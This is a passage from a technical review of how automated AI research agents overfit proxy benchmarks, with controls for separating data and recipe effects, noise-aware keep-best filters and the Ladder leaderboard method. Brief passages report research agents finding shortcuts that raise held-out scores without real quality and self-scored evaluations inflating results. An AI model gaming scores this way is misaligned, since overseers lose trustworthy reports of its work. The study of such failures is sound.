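of their expected scores on fresh tasks of the same kind. If a search fixes 700 candidates in advance, *M* is 700. If it instead chooses each candidate after learning whether the last one was an improvement, every answer can double the number of possible outcomes, so 50 answers allow up to 2⁵⁰ models, or about 10¹⁵.

With 5,000 tasks and *δ* = 5%, the limit is 3.2 points for the fixed list and 6.2 for the adaptive search. With 100 tasks, the limits are 23 and 44 points. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are much smaller. But they suggest that a proxy with few tasks is a bigger problem than a large number of trials, because the limit grows very slowly with *M*.

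Bertran and colleagues also had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, sometimes for several hundred rounds. The agents saw only the total score on a validation set of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. On all eight datasets, this score stayed close to the score on held-out data.

Their explanation is that good training strategies can be described in a few words, too few to include much detail about the validation set. To test this, they gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the original agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The fresh agent came close to the original agent's performance or beat it at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

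They then tried to cause overfitting by giving the agents direct access to the validation examples, telling them to maximise the validation score by any means, and making some of the tasks easier to overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents working from a short description could not reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed to reproduce the results at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

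Some apparent overfitting by research agents has turned out to be unreliable scoring. Earlier agents got worse when they ran for longer, and their developers blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, saw similar stagnation on 30 MLE-bench contests when agents divided the data themselves and reported their own scores. The average final position was near the 57th percentile after 24 hours and slightly lower after 72. When a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden data, the average rose from the 72nd percentile to the 76th between 24 and 72 hours.

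To check for overfitting, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also chose the final models in two ways, using either the data that had guided the search or data the search had never used. The choice of data made only a marginal difference. They warn that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

Results on smaller proxies are less certain. *MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes a company's automated search through about 5,000 configurations of a video safety classifier. The search scored every configuration on the same 592 videos, which it also used to analyse errors, choose models and decide when to stop. Between its seventh and eighth versions, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe videos) rose from 0.9849 to 0.9851, while total errors rose from 11 to 12. Kim and Park acknowledge that reusing one evaluation set risks overfitting.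 They ran some robustness checks but had no fresh set of videos to determine whether the search had overfitted.

Feedback on individual items seems to increase the risk, judging by the stored answers in the Quran study and the overfitting that Bertran and colleagues provoked. It can also speed up the search. In one pair of arms, Smith replaced detailed feedback with a single score, and the average best proxy score fell from 0.861 to 0.823. It is unclear whether the 0.038 gain from detailed feedback would have carried over to the full benchmark.

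Most of the reassuring studies tested models on new examples of the same kind. They show that a search can avoid fitting particular examples, but exploiting a quirk shared by all the examples would raise the held-out score too. Akhbari cites automated research agents that found such shortcuts, which worked on held-out data without reflecting real quality.

*Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a way to tell over-optimisation from a mismatch between benchmarks. The researchers compared 12 edits from published training recipes, already known to help, with 8 edits designed to raise only the proxy score. They calculated the share of each proxy gain that carried over to a separate audit metric. This share averaged 0.93 for the known improvements and 0.11 for the proxy-only edits. Because the gains from the known improvements carried over almost completely, a mismatch between the benchmarks is a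 less likely explanation for the lower shares in the automated loop. However, the evidence is weaker because the two sets of edits had only one research task in common.

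## Separating the effect of the data from the effect of the recipe

Automated searches often change several things about a candidate at once. Suppose a candidate with new training data and a new learning rate sets a record on the proxy but gains little on the full benchmark. Its scores can't show whether the data or the learning rate produced the record, or which is worth keeping. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) had this problem when it compared chat models that shared a base model but differed in training algorithm, data and output format. It could not determine which of these caused the differences in behaviour.

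A search can separate the two effects by training two more models. Here, the recipe means everything in training except the data: the optimiser, learning rate, schedule, answer format and choice of checkpoint.

### The two-by-two control

The control trains a model on each combination of old or new data with the old or new recipe, then scores all four models on both benchmarks. Let *P*₀₀ be the proxy score with the old data and old recipe, *P*₁₀ the score with only the data changed, *P*₀₁ the score with only the recipe changed, and *P*₁₁ the score with both changed. Then

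Data effect = *P*₁₀ − *P*₀₀

Recipe effect = *P*₀₁ − *P*₀₀

Interaction = *P*₁₁ − *P*₁₀ − *P*₀₁ + *P*₀₀

These add up to the total change, *P*₁₁ − *P*₀₀. The interaction is the effect of making both changes together minus the sum of their separate effects. The same formulas apply to the full benchmark.

In this invented example, the scores have no noise.

| Training run | Proxy score | Full benchmark score |
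|---|---|---|
| Old data, old recipe | 40 | 30 |
| New data, old recipe | 41 | 32 |
| Old data, new recipe | 46 | 30 |
| New data, new recipe | 47 | 32 |

The data effect is 1 point on the proxy and 2 points on the full benchmark, while the recipe effect is 6 points on the proxy and 0 on the full benchmark. The interaction between data and recipe is zero on both. The recipe therefore accounts for most of the improvement that set the proxy record, but only the data improved the full benchmark score.

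Someone who saw only the first and last rows, a gain of 7 points on the proxy and 2 on the full benchmark, might conclude that the proxy exaggerates all gains by a similar amount. A search that tested the changes separately on the proxy would keep the recipe but might well make the worse error of discarding the data, since a gain of 1 point is easy to mistake for noise.

Real scores are noisy, and the interaction is the hardest of the three to measure because it combines four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 4.9 points, as with 100 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, the standard error is 6.9 points for the data effect and 9.8 for the interaction. If the interaction is small, averaging the data effect over both recipes uses all four runs and reduces its standard error to 4.9. Even then, the full benchmark would need about 2,100 tasks for a data effect of 2 points to equal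 two standard errors, or about half as many if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks.

Testing on more tasks doesn't reduce the noise from the training seed. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes an experiment that trained small language models to use tools, with a narrow or a diverse dataset and a high or a low learning rate. The largest effect was a difference between the datasets at the low learning rate, but two runs with the same dataset and learning rate differed by about as much when only the seed changed. The paper therefore calls the effect an unreplicated observation.

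### When the data effect depends on the recipe

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which documents a small open language model, includes a two-by-two experiment in which the effect of the data clearly depended on the learning-rate schedule. The schedule was either cosine, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, or warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which keeps it high and lowers it quickly at the end. The other factor was whether the last 10% of training used a larger share of curated data. WSD with more curated data had the best average score, 38.10, but adding curated data to the cosine schedule slightly lowered the score. In a separate comparison, changing the schedule alone made little difference. A search that tried one change at a time could easily have discarded both changes.

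The report attributes the slight decline to the cosine schedule, which leaves the learning rate too low at the end for the model to adapt to the new data. The decline could also be noise, but a much larger study supports the report's explanation. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs that continued training language models on a mixture of web text and a fixed amount of specialised data, usually mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. With a constant learning rate, saving it for the end was better.

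The order reversed because data that arrives when the learning rate is very low has little effect on the model. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, introducing the specialised data well before starting to lower the learning rate worked best. A search that compared these data schedules under only one learning-rate schedule would have reached a conclusion that was false under the other.

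The scoring scale can also create an interaction. Suppose a model solves 50% of the tasks, and the new data and the new recipe each triple its odds of solving any task. Either change alone raises the score to 75%, and both together raise it to 90%. The interaction is 90 − 75 − 75 + 50 = −10 points, even though neither change made the other less effective. The size of the interaction depends on how close the scores are to 100%, so the same two changes can have a large interaction on an easy proxy and almost none on a hard full benchmark.

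When the interaction between the data and the recipe is large, the data has no single effect, so the useful figure is its effect under the recipe the final model will use.

### What to hold equal

The four runs can isolate the data and the recipe only if nothing else differs between them. The main things to match are:

- The starting model. If the candidate continues from the incumbent's weights while the baseline starts from the original model, the candidate has also had more training.
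- The number of tokens. Equal numbers of examples aren't enough, because one dataset's examples may be longer. Equal tokens can also mean unequal repetition. *It's All Training* (2026) compares models trained on about the same amount of text, but one dataset was so small that its model went through it 17 times, while another model went through its data about 1.2 times.
- The number of training steps. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the order of two optimisers can flip as the learning rate falls, so the comparison should use finished runs.
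- Tuning effort. Wen, Hall and Ma also tested optimisers whose developers had reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. Against a well-tuned baseline, the advantage shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.
- The answer format. A model trained to answer in the form that the benchmark expects has an advantage that may have nothing to do with its knowledge.
- Evaluation settings. These include the prompt, the length limit, the number of attempts and the program that extracts the answer.
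- The random seeds. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ways of selecting training data, some of which include a random step. It ran every version with the same three seeds and compared the results seed by seed, so that a lucky random selection would not favour one version.

Unequal tuning is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary diligence. Suppose a search tries ten learning rates with the new data and three with the old, all equally good. By the earlier figures for 100 tasks, the winner's curse would make the new data appear about 3.4 points better on average, even if it made no difference.

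*Apertus* (2025) compares the architecture and training recipe of Apertus, an open language model, with those of OLMo2, another open model. To remove any difference in data, the Apertus team ran OLMo2's data-loading code, saved the resulting tokens, and trained their own model on them in the same order. But the comparison covers only the first 20,000 steps, and Wen, Hall and Ma's results suggest that the ranking could change later in training.

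### How answer format alone can move a proxy

*EvoMaster* (Zhu, Cai et al., 2026) describes two cases in which an AI agent trained a small language model for GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The official scoring program looks for a letter after the word "ANSWER", so a model that gives the right answer in another format gets no credit.

One of the models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), scored zero on the agent's 40-question proxy before training because it wrote sentences such as "The correct answer is D" instead of the required line. The agent trained it on science and medical multiple-choice questions in the right format. The program could then read 95% of its answers, and the proxy score rose to 67.5%.

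This kind of score is the share of answers the scoring program can read, multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. The trained model scored 0.95 × 0.71. The untrained model had no readable answers, so its score gave no information about how much science it knew. It may have known nearly as much as the trained model. Rescoring its original answers with a more lenient program could have tested this without further training.

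On the full GPQA benchmark, the trained model scored 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Learning the format probably helped here too, because the official program requires the same line. But a model that formats its answers correctly and guesses at random would do just as well. Another likely cause of the fall from 67.5% to 22.8% is that the proxy questions were easier. The agent's records label the proxy score "mmlu", which suggests that the questions came from MMLU, an easier test. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy overestimated the final score, but note that it revealed the untrained model's main problem.

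In the other case, the agent trained Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The first version answered none of 20 questions correctly because it had learned to copy the instruction about how to answer. The agent removed a similar instruction from the training answers and trained again on the same questions, and the score rose to 25%. The final model scored 30.1% on the full benchmark, about 2.4 standard errors above guessing. The format change was probably the main reason for the proxy gain, but the agent had also lowered the learning rate and chosen an earlier checkpoint, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the three changes.

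One way to control for format is to teach it to the baseline too. *It's All Training* tests whether a 600-million-parameter model benefited from its synthetic training data. The researchers trained two otherwise identical models on text from Wikipedia and from educational PDFs, but neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers. They then trained both briefly on conversations and multiple-choice questions, which added about 0.2% to the computation. The model trained on synthetic data still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones, so format can't explain the whole lead. But the extra training included no worked reasoning, so the models may still have differed in how they approached a question.

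### Restarting every round from the same stack

The Amazon search applied similar controls to a whole campaign. Its eight agents start each round from fixed code, which is part of a stack that also includes a starting model and a data pipeline. A human had checked this stack, and a winning recipe never overwrites it. One of the agents reruns the baseline, which provides an estimate of the noise.

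Shi and colleagues adopted this design after an earlier one failed. In that version, specialised agents handed unfinished work to one another, as a human research team might. This accumulated "unobserved variance" along with the intended changes, according to Shi and colleagues. If a model wins partly because of a lucky seed and becomes the next starting point, every later candidate inherits that advantage. Restarting from the same stack gives a recipe from round 4 the same starting point as one from round 1.

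The main drawback is the compute required. Researchers can train a 124-million-parameter model many times to average out noise, but at 30 billion parameters each repeat is another full training run on a GPU cluster. The baseline takes up one eighth of the runs, yet gives only a rough estimate of the noise. With one baseline run in each of four rounds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate.

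The fixed stack also doesn't keep the recipe completely fixed. The search policy changes after each round and includes a "standing recipe" of training settings that later candidates inherit. If the baseline agent runs the original settings while another agent adds new data under the inherited ones, the difference between their scores combines a data effect with a recipe effect. Separating them would take one more run, with the inherited settings and the original data. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of how well agents choose training data. It has a related problem, because the agents also set the learning rate and several other hyperparameters.

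### When a fixed recipe is unfair to some data

Comparing datasets under one recipe can be unfair because the recipe may suit some datasets better than others. In this invented example, higher scores are better.

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Dataset B | 39 | 42 | 42 |

Dataset A appears slightly better at the low learning rate, but dataset B is better by 5 points at the high one. If the team will tune the learning rate for whichever dataset it chooses, B is the right choice.

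Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a reversal like this in practice. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on a popular web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. At one common learning rate, the original dataset gave better results, but at a slightly higher one the stricter version did. They argue that the right way to judge a dataset is by its best result after tuning:

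Best dataset = the *D* that minimises min over *λ* of loss(*D*, *λ*)

where *λ* stands for the training settings.

Wang and colleagues tested how well small runs predict the ranking of datasets on larger models. They trained small models and larger ones, with up to 1 billion parameters, on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small-model and large-model results was below 0.75, and choosing a dataset from the small-model results could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25 compared with the best choice. When the small models used learning rates well below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92. The researchers recommend rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual for small test runs.

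Their explanation starts from the change in validation loss after a single training step:

Δloss ≈ −*η* (*g*ᵥ · *g*) + ½ *η*² (*g*ᵀ *H* *g*)

Here *η* is the learning rate, *g* is the gradient on the training data, *g*ᵥ is the gradient on the validation data, and *H* describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the training data moves the model in the right direction. It dominates when *η* is tiny, but the second term grows faster as *η* increases and can change how the datasets rank.

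The formula explains why dataset rankings reverse better than it explains why a tiny learning rate would prevent this. Suppose the change in loss is −10*η* + 6*η*² for one dataset and −8*η* + 2*η*² for another. The first dataset is better when *η* is tiny, but at their best learning rates the first lowers the loss by about 4.2 and the second by 8. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that the order at a tiny rate will match the order after tuning. The case for tiny rates rests on the experiments and a proof for a simplified kind of very wide network. The experiments cover only single-pass pretraining, so the advice may not apply to searches that fine-tune a model on repeated examples.

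*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of comparisons under a fixed recipe. It covers 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and 3 seeds. The training settings for each size came from a formula and were the same for every dataset. Training took about 820,000 GPU hours, which at $3 an hour would cost about $2.5 million.

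Magnusson and colleagues tested how often a small run picks the better dataset by comparing every pair of datasets at 150 million and 1 billion parameters, using the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The two sizes agreed on the better dataset for about 80% of pairs. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same amount of computation. The standard deviation between seeds was as much as 2 points at the largest size, so some of the wrong predictions probably involved datasets that were nearly equal.

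At small sizes, replacing accuracy with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer often helped. That probability can improve before the model starts getting questions right. On two sets of programming problems, accuracy in small models predicted almost nothing, while the probability measure picked the better dataset about 80% of the time. The probability measure didn't help with the two mathematics benchmarks.

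Wang and colleagues criticise *DataDecide* for using the same settings with every dataset, but the two studies agree fairly well on how reliable ordinary small runs are. If scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs are in the right order, close to the 80% in *DataDecide*, while 0.92 means that about 88% are. However, *DataDecide* predicts benchmark accuracy when the large model also uses untuned settings, while Wang and colleagues predict the loss of a tuned model.

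Comparing datasets with a fixed recipe is appropriate when the final run will use that recipe. If someone will retune the final model, tuning the recipe separately for each dataset is a better guide, as long as every dataset gets the same number of tuning attempts. A check that takes less compute is to train on each dataset at two learning rates. If the datasets rank in the same order at both rates, the choice of rate is less likely to affect the comparison.

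### Giving every model the same preparation

The format problem in GPQA is an example of a wider difficulty: some models have had more practice at a particular kind of test than others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune each model on the benchmark's own training questions, for five passes at each of three learning rates.
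2. Keep the version that does best on a separate validation set.
3. Score that version on the test questions.

All models get the same training data and the same tuning effort, but each can use the learning rate that suits it.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The extra training raised the average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs they put in the same order rose from about 76% to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

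This suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks came from unequal preparation. If the same is true of a proxy and a full benchmark, preparing all candidates the same way could make the proxy's ranking more reliable. However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the candidates in a search are usually much more alike. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Excluding them may have made the agreement look stronger than it was.

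Unlike an ordinary evaluation, the method measures how good a model can become after training for a task, which is useful for choosing a base model or a checkpoint to develop further. But if people will use the candidate as it is, its ability to follow the answer format is part of its quality, and training every candidate for the task first would hide a real advantage. Many newer benchmarks also have no training questions, and fine-tuning every candidate can take more compute than the evaluation itself.

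### When four full runs cost too much

A search normally includes two of the four combinations of data and recipe already, since the incumbent uses the old data and recipe and the candidate uses the new ones. The complete control therefore takes two extra training runs, which can be reserved for candidates that are about to replace the incumbent. The table lists options that need less compute.

| Design | Extra training | What it can't identify |
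|---|---|---|
| Train with the new data and old recipe only | One full run | Whether the rest of the gain comes from the recipe or the interaction |
| Branch two runs from one partly trained checkpoint | Two short runs | The effect of the same data earlier in training |
| Run all four combinations on a small model | Four small runs | Whether the effects stay the same at full size |
| Change one thing at a time against a shared baseline | One run per change | Any interaction |
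| Rescore existing answers with a lenient program | None | Any effect other than answer format |

With only the new-data run, the invented example would have proxy scores of 40 for the baseline, 41 with the new data, and 47 with both the new data and the new recipe. The data alone added 1 point, and changing the recipe as well added another 6. But those 6 points could come from a recipe that works with any data or from one that works only with the new data.

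The *Index SLM Technical Report* gives an example of branching, in which two runs started from the same checkpoint and continued for 50,000 steps. The only difference was that one run included 7% instruction data, such as questions with answers. This raised the score on MMLU from 43.8% to 51.2% and more than doubled the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 12.8% to 28.9%. However, the score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, fell from 63.2% to 57.8%. The comparison isolates the effect of the instruction data at the end of training, but it doesn't show whether the data taught the model new knowledge or just how to answer test questions.

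The developers of Apertus tested their design changes one at a time on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then combined those that helped and tested the combination at 3 billion. The combined version reached the baseline's final loss with 30% to 40% fewer tokens. As with Karpathy's 20 changes, this is good evidence that the changes help when combined, but not that every one of them contributes.

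A search can also test three changes, such as new data, a new learning rate and a new answer format, in four runs instead of the eight a complete design needs. One run changes nothing, and each of the others changes a different pair. The estimated data effect is the average score of the two runs with new data minus the average of the two without it. Every estimate uses all four runs, but an interaction between the learning rate and the format would distort the estimated data effect by half the size of the interaction. If those two changes together gained 4 points more than the sum of their separate effects, the data would appear 2 points less useful than it is.

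## Keeping the best result so far, and deciding what to keep

The usual rule in an automated search is to keep the highest-scoring model so far, both as the base for new candidates and as the final result. This prevents the search from ending with a worse model than one it found earlier, provided the score ranks the models correctly. But noise produces new high scores even when the models haven't improved, so a good rule for keeping a candidate should require more than a higher score.

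### Finishing on a worse model

In the *ParetoRSI-Gym* experiments, Wang and colleagues gave AI agents five rounds to choose training data that would improve a small language model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. After each round, the agent saw the model's scores on five proxy benchmarks with 150 to 200 questions each. It never saw the held-out benchmarks, which cover the same subjects with different questions. Three agent systems each worked on three starting models, for a total of nine configurations.

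In seven of the nine, the last round did not have the highest average proxy score. The table shows the effect on Claude Code, the most successful agent. The gains are averages over the five held-out benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Starting model | Gain of the proxy-best model | Gain of the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +1.7 | −0.7 |
| Ministral-3-3B | +5.3 | +4.6 |
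| Olmo-3-7B | about 0 | −1.0 |
| Average | +2.3 | +1.0 |

Keeping the final model would have lost more than half of the gain. The held-out benchmarks played no part in choosing the round, so selection did not inflate the 2.3 points. The 1.3-point difference is a little over two standard errors if training noise was similar for all three models (the paper reports it only for Qwen3-4B). But much of the average gain comes from one result, Ministral's 14.8-point gain in medicine. Wang and colleagues attribute part of that gain to the model learning to end its answers with an option letter. Without the Ministral result in medicine, the average gain is about 1.4 points.

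It also helps to keep earlier models that were never the best. In one run with Ministral, the second round improved mathematics and code but left medicine 7.8 points below the starting model. The agent dropped that model and went back to the one from round 1. Round 3 then produced the best model of the run, with an average held-out gain of 7.4 points, compared with 5.9 and 4.7 in the last two rounds. A program that saved only the latest model could not have gone back to round 1 or delivered the round 3 model at the end.

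### When the best score is misleading

Tracking the best result so far does not help if the score itself is wrong. In the Amazon campaign, it would have kept the round 3 candidate, which scored 0.93 on the internal test and 0.85 on the leaderboard, over the round 4 candidate, which scored 0.89 on the internal test and 0.86 on the leaderboard. In Smith's DNA study, it would have kept a program that had a proxy score of 1.020 but returned no motifs.

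Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about their own proxies, writing that proxy gains "directly translate" to held-out gains. They support this with a plot of one configuration, Codex with Qwen3-4B. But in their results table, that configuration's average held-out gain is about 0.3 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.9 from the training seeds. On code, the plot shows held-out gains of up to 11 points, while the table shows an average loss of 1.2 points over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.9.

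Results for the other configurations are also mixed. The proxy-best models gained an average of 0.6 points with Codex and lost 0.3 with CheetahClaw, an open-source agent. The results do support the weaker claim that the proxy-best round was usually a better choice than the last round. Where the two differed, the last round's model scored lower in 24 of 35 combinations of configuration and subject.

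*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) estimates how much choosing a better final submission could raise an agent's medal rate. Agents spent up to 24 hours on each of 22 Kaggle contests from MLE-bench, guided by validation scores, which were measured on data held back from training. The best agent earned a medal in 47.7% of its attempts. If the agents had submitted the candidate with the best test score instead of the best validation score, the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method. This gain is an upper limit, because choosing by test score favors candidates that scored well by luck, and the medals depend on those same scores.

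Better scoring can remove some of this loss. In their later system, Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final model. A separate program did all the scoring. With this setup, the chosen model was only about 4 percentile points behind the one with the best test score, though this is a different measure from the medal rate.

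### How many records are false

Suppose a search starts with an incumbent and tries 100 candidates, all exactly as good as the incumbent. Each gets one noisy score, with independent errors, and the filter keeps a candidate if it beats the best score so far. The first candidate has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the incumbent. The next has to be the best of three scores, which has a probability of 1/3, and candidate *k* has to be the best of *k* + 1. The expected number of false records is therefore

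1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 = *H*₁₀₁ − 1 ≈ 4.2

where *H*₁₀₁ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/101. The plot of the running best would show about four improvements, and all of them would be luck.

The formula doesn't depend on the amount of noise, so testing on more tasks makes false records smaller but, among exactly equal candidates, no less frequent. Their expected number grows slowly with the length of the search, to about 6.1 for 700 candidates. But a real improvement can make false records more frequent again. Suppose the 51st of 100 candidates is much better than the incumbent, and every other candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent at the time it is tested. The new incumbent's score comes from a single candidate, so later candidates can beat it by luck more easily than they could beat the old record, which was the highest of many equal candidates' scores. The expected number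 of false records over the 100 candidates then rises to about 7.

False records are harmful mainly because later candidates have to beat them. After 100 equal candidates, the best score is about 2.5 standard errors too high, which is 12.3 points with 100 tasks and a pass rate of 40%. A candidate that is truly 5 points better than the incumbent must then score another 7.3 points above its own true pass rate to match the record, which happens about 7% of the time. The search can therefore stall while good candidates are still arriving, and the flat curve makes it look as if there are none left to find.

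Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe bugs in agents' own evaluation code that produced perfect validation scores. The search then made no further progress, because no later candidate could beat a perfect score.

### Measuring the incumbent again

Scoring the incumbent again alongside every candidate, with fresh tasks for both, removes the benefit of the incumbent's old luck. But a candidate of equal quality then wins half the time, so about 50 of the 100 equal candidates would replace the incumbent. A candidate that is 2 points worse would still win about 39% of the time, and because the old record isn't preserved, the search can gradually get worse.

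The rule therefore needs a margin. If a candidate must win by at least 1.64 standard errors of the difference, only 5% of equal candidates pass. The table compares the rules, again for a pass rate near 40%.

| Rule | Equal candidates kept, out of 100 | Chance of keeping a candidate that is 5 points better |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the stored record, 100 tasks | 4.2 | 7% once the record is 12.3 points too high |
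| Beat the re-measured incumbent, 100 tasks | 50 | 76% |
| The same with a margin | 5 | 18% |
| The same with a margin and a paired comparison | 5 | 49% |
| The same with 400 tasks | 5 | 94% |

The last two rows assume the two models' results correlate at 0.8 across tasks. The margin solves the problem of false keeps but makes the filter miss most real improvements until pairing and extra tasks reduce the noise.

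### Building a better filter

A better filter starts with cheap checks and does the expensive ones only for candidates that survive. The following pseudocode puts them in order.

```
incumbent = proxy_best = confirmed_best = baseline

for each candidate:
    # Paired comparison
    gain, error = compare(candidate, incumbent, screening_tasks)
    log the candidate, its scores and the decision
    if candidate has the highest proxy score so far:
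        proxy_best = candidate

    # Margin above noise
    if gain < 0.84 * error: discard

    # Repeat seeds
    train both recipes with two more seeds each
    if average gain < 0.84 * its error: discard

    # Guarded task types
    for each guarded type:
        if loss > 2 * error for that type: discard

    # Confirmation run on tasks the search has never used
    gain, error = compare(candidate, incumbent, fresh_tasks)
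    if gain < 1.64 * error: discard

    # Update
    incumbent = candidate
    if incumbent has a full benchmark score that beats
       confirmed_best by the margin:
        confirmed_best = incumbent
```

"Discard" here means moving on to the next candidate, while keeping the log entry.

The first margin is deliberately low, at 0.84 standard errors, because an improvement rejected at this stage may be lost permanently. This margin lets through 20% of candidates that are only equal to the current best, but these false passes only take some extra computation.

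Training each recipe three times instead of once reduces the part of the error that comes from the seeds by about 42%. Three runs are too few to estimate that error reliably, so it is better to pool the spread from many recipes than to recalculate it for each candidate.

The guard stops a large gain on one type of task from offsetting a loss on another. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Claude Code's proxy-best version of Qwen3-4B gained 6.9 points on code but lost 4.4 on mathematics, a loss that an average would hide. But a rule against any observed loss would be much too strict. Suppose there are five guarded types, and a candidate is truly 2 points better on each, with a standard error of 4 points and independent errors. It would show a gain on all five only 16% of the time. Allowing losses of up to two standard errors rejects only about 11% of candidates that change nothing, and an even smaller share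 of those that help on every type. However, with a small sample of each type, a candidate with a real loss of several points can pass.

The confirmation run has to use tasks that weren't used in selection, because the screening score of any candidate that passes the screen is probably too high. The search should record the gain from the confirmation run, not the screen. Even the confirmed gain is slightly too high on average, because candidates are kept only if they clear a threshold.

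### What the confirmation run adds

The benefit depends on how many candidates are better. Suppose 10% are, and a simpler filter has only a screen and a confirmation run. If the screen passes 80% of the better candidates and 20% of the others, then out of 1,000 candidates it passes 80 that are better and 180 that are not, so 31% of the survivors are real improvements. If the confirmation run then passes 80% of the better survivors and 5% of the rest, 64 better candidates and 9 others remain, and 88% of the kept candidates are real improvements.

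Adding the confirmation run means losing 36 of the 100 real improvements, compared with 20 with the screen alone. The confirmation run also has to be more precise, so it needs about 2.2 times as many tasks as the screen to pass 80% of the candidates with a given gain. For a gain of 5 points, a pass rate near 40% and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, that means about 590 tasks instead of 270.

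The share of real improvements among candidates can be much lower, down to 4% in Hu and Tang's experiments. At that rate, 73% of the candidates kept after the same two stages would be real improvements. The calculation also assumes that the two stages make independent errors. If a candidate passes the screen by exploiting a quirk of the proxy, it will pass again on fresh proxy tasks with the same quirk. Only a confirmation run on different tasks, ideally the full benchmark, can catch this.

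### Keeping two records

The filter keeps the proxy best and the confirmed best separately because they have different uses. The confirmed best is the model to hand over. The proxy best shows how far the search has raised the proxy score, and if the two diverge, the proxy best is the first candidate to examine for a quirk.

Each record should include everything needed to reproduce the model, such as the weights, code, data version and seed, and list the tasks that produced the score. The best score on 20 easy tasks and the best score on the full benchmark should be kept as separate records. The confirmed best should change only after a full evaluation, however high the proxy score is.

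### The Ladder

A filter can also limit how much a search learns about its test set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a method for machine-learning contests, where participants submit many entries and see a score for each. The Ladder measures error, so lower is better, and works as follows:

1. Choose a step size *η*, and set the recorded best error to infinity.
2. Measure the new entry's error on the test set.
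3. If this error is lower than the record by more than *η*, round it to the nearest multiple of *η*, make it the new record and show it to the participant.
4. Otherwise, show the old record again.

The Ladder withholds small differences in score because a participant could otherwise exploit them. For example, someone could submit hundreds of sets of random yes-or-no answers, select those that scored slightly above 50%, and take a majority vote. The combined answers would do well on that test set but no better than guessing on new questions. With the Ladder, most of the random entries would return the previous best score.

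If the test set has *n* examples, the guarantee after *k* entries is

Pr( |*R*\* − *R*ₖ| > *ε* + *η* ) ≤ exp( −2*ε*²*n* + (1/*η* + 2) ln(4*k*/*η*) + 1 )

where *R*ₖ is the recorded error and *R*\* is the lowest true error of any entry so far. The proof counts the possible histories. Errors lie between 0 and 1 and each new record is lower by at least roughly *η*, so there can be only about 1/*η* records. A history is fully described by when the records occurred and what their values were, which leaves relatively few possibilities for the search to exploit. With a well-chosen step, the error grows only with the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow with the square root of the number of entries.

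These worst-case guarantees are loose. For 700 entries and 5,000 test examples, even the best step size guarantees accuracy only to within about 20 points at 95% confidence. With 100 examples, the formula guarantees nothing useful. In practice, the Ladder did much better. An attack designed to create as much bias as possible produced only a little, and on entries from a real Kaggle contest, the Ladder's leaderboard was very close to Kaggle's own.

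Bertran and colleagues used a stricter version with their research agents. The agent learns only whether a candidate beat the best so far, and the search stops after a fixed number of improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 candidates and at most 7 improvements, the guarantee is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. A filter that accepts fewer candidates therefore reveals less about the test set. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores. The strategies they were choosing between probably differed enough for a yes or no to be sufficient.

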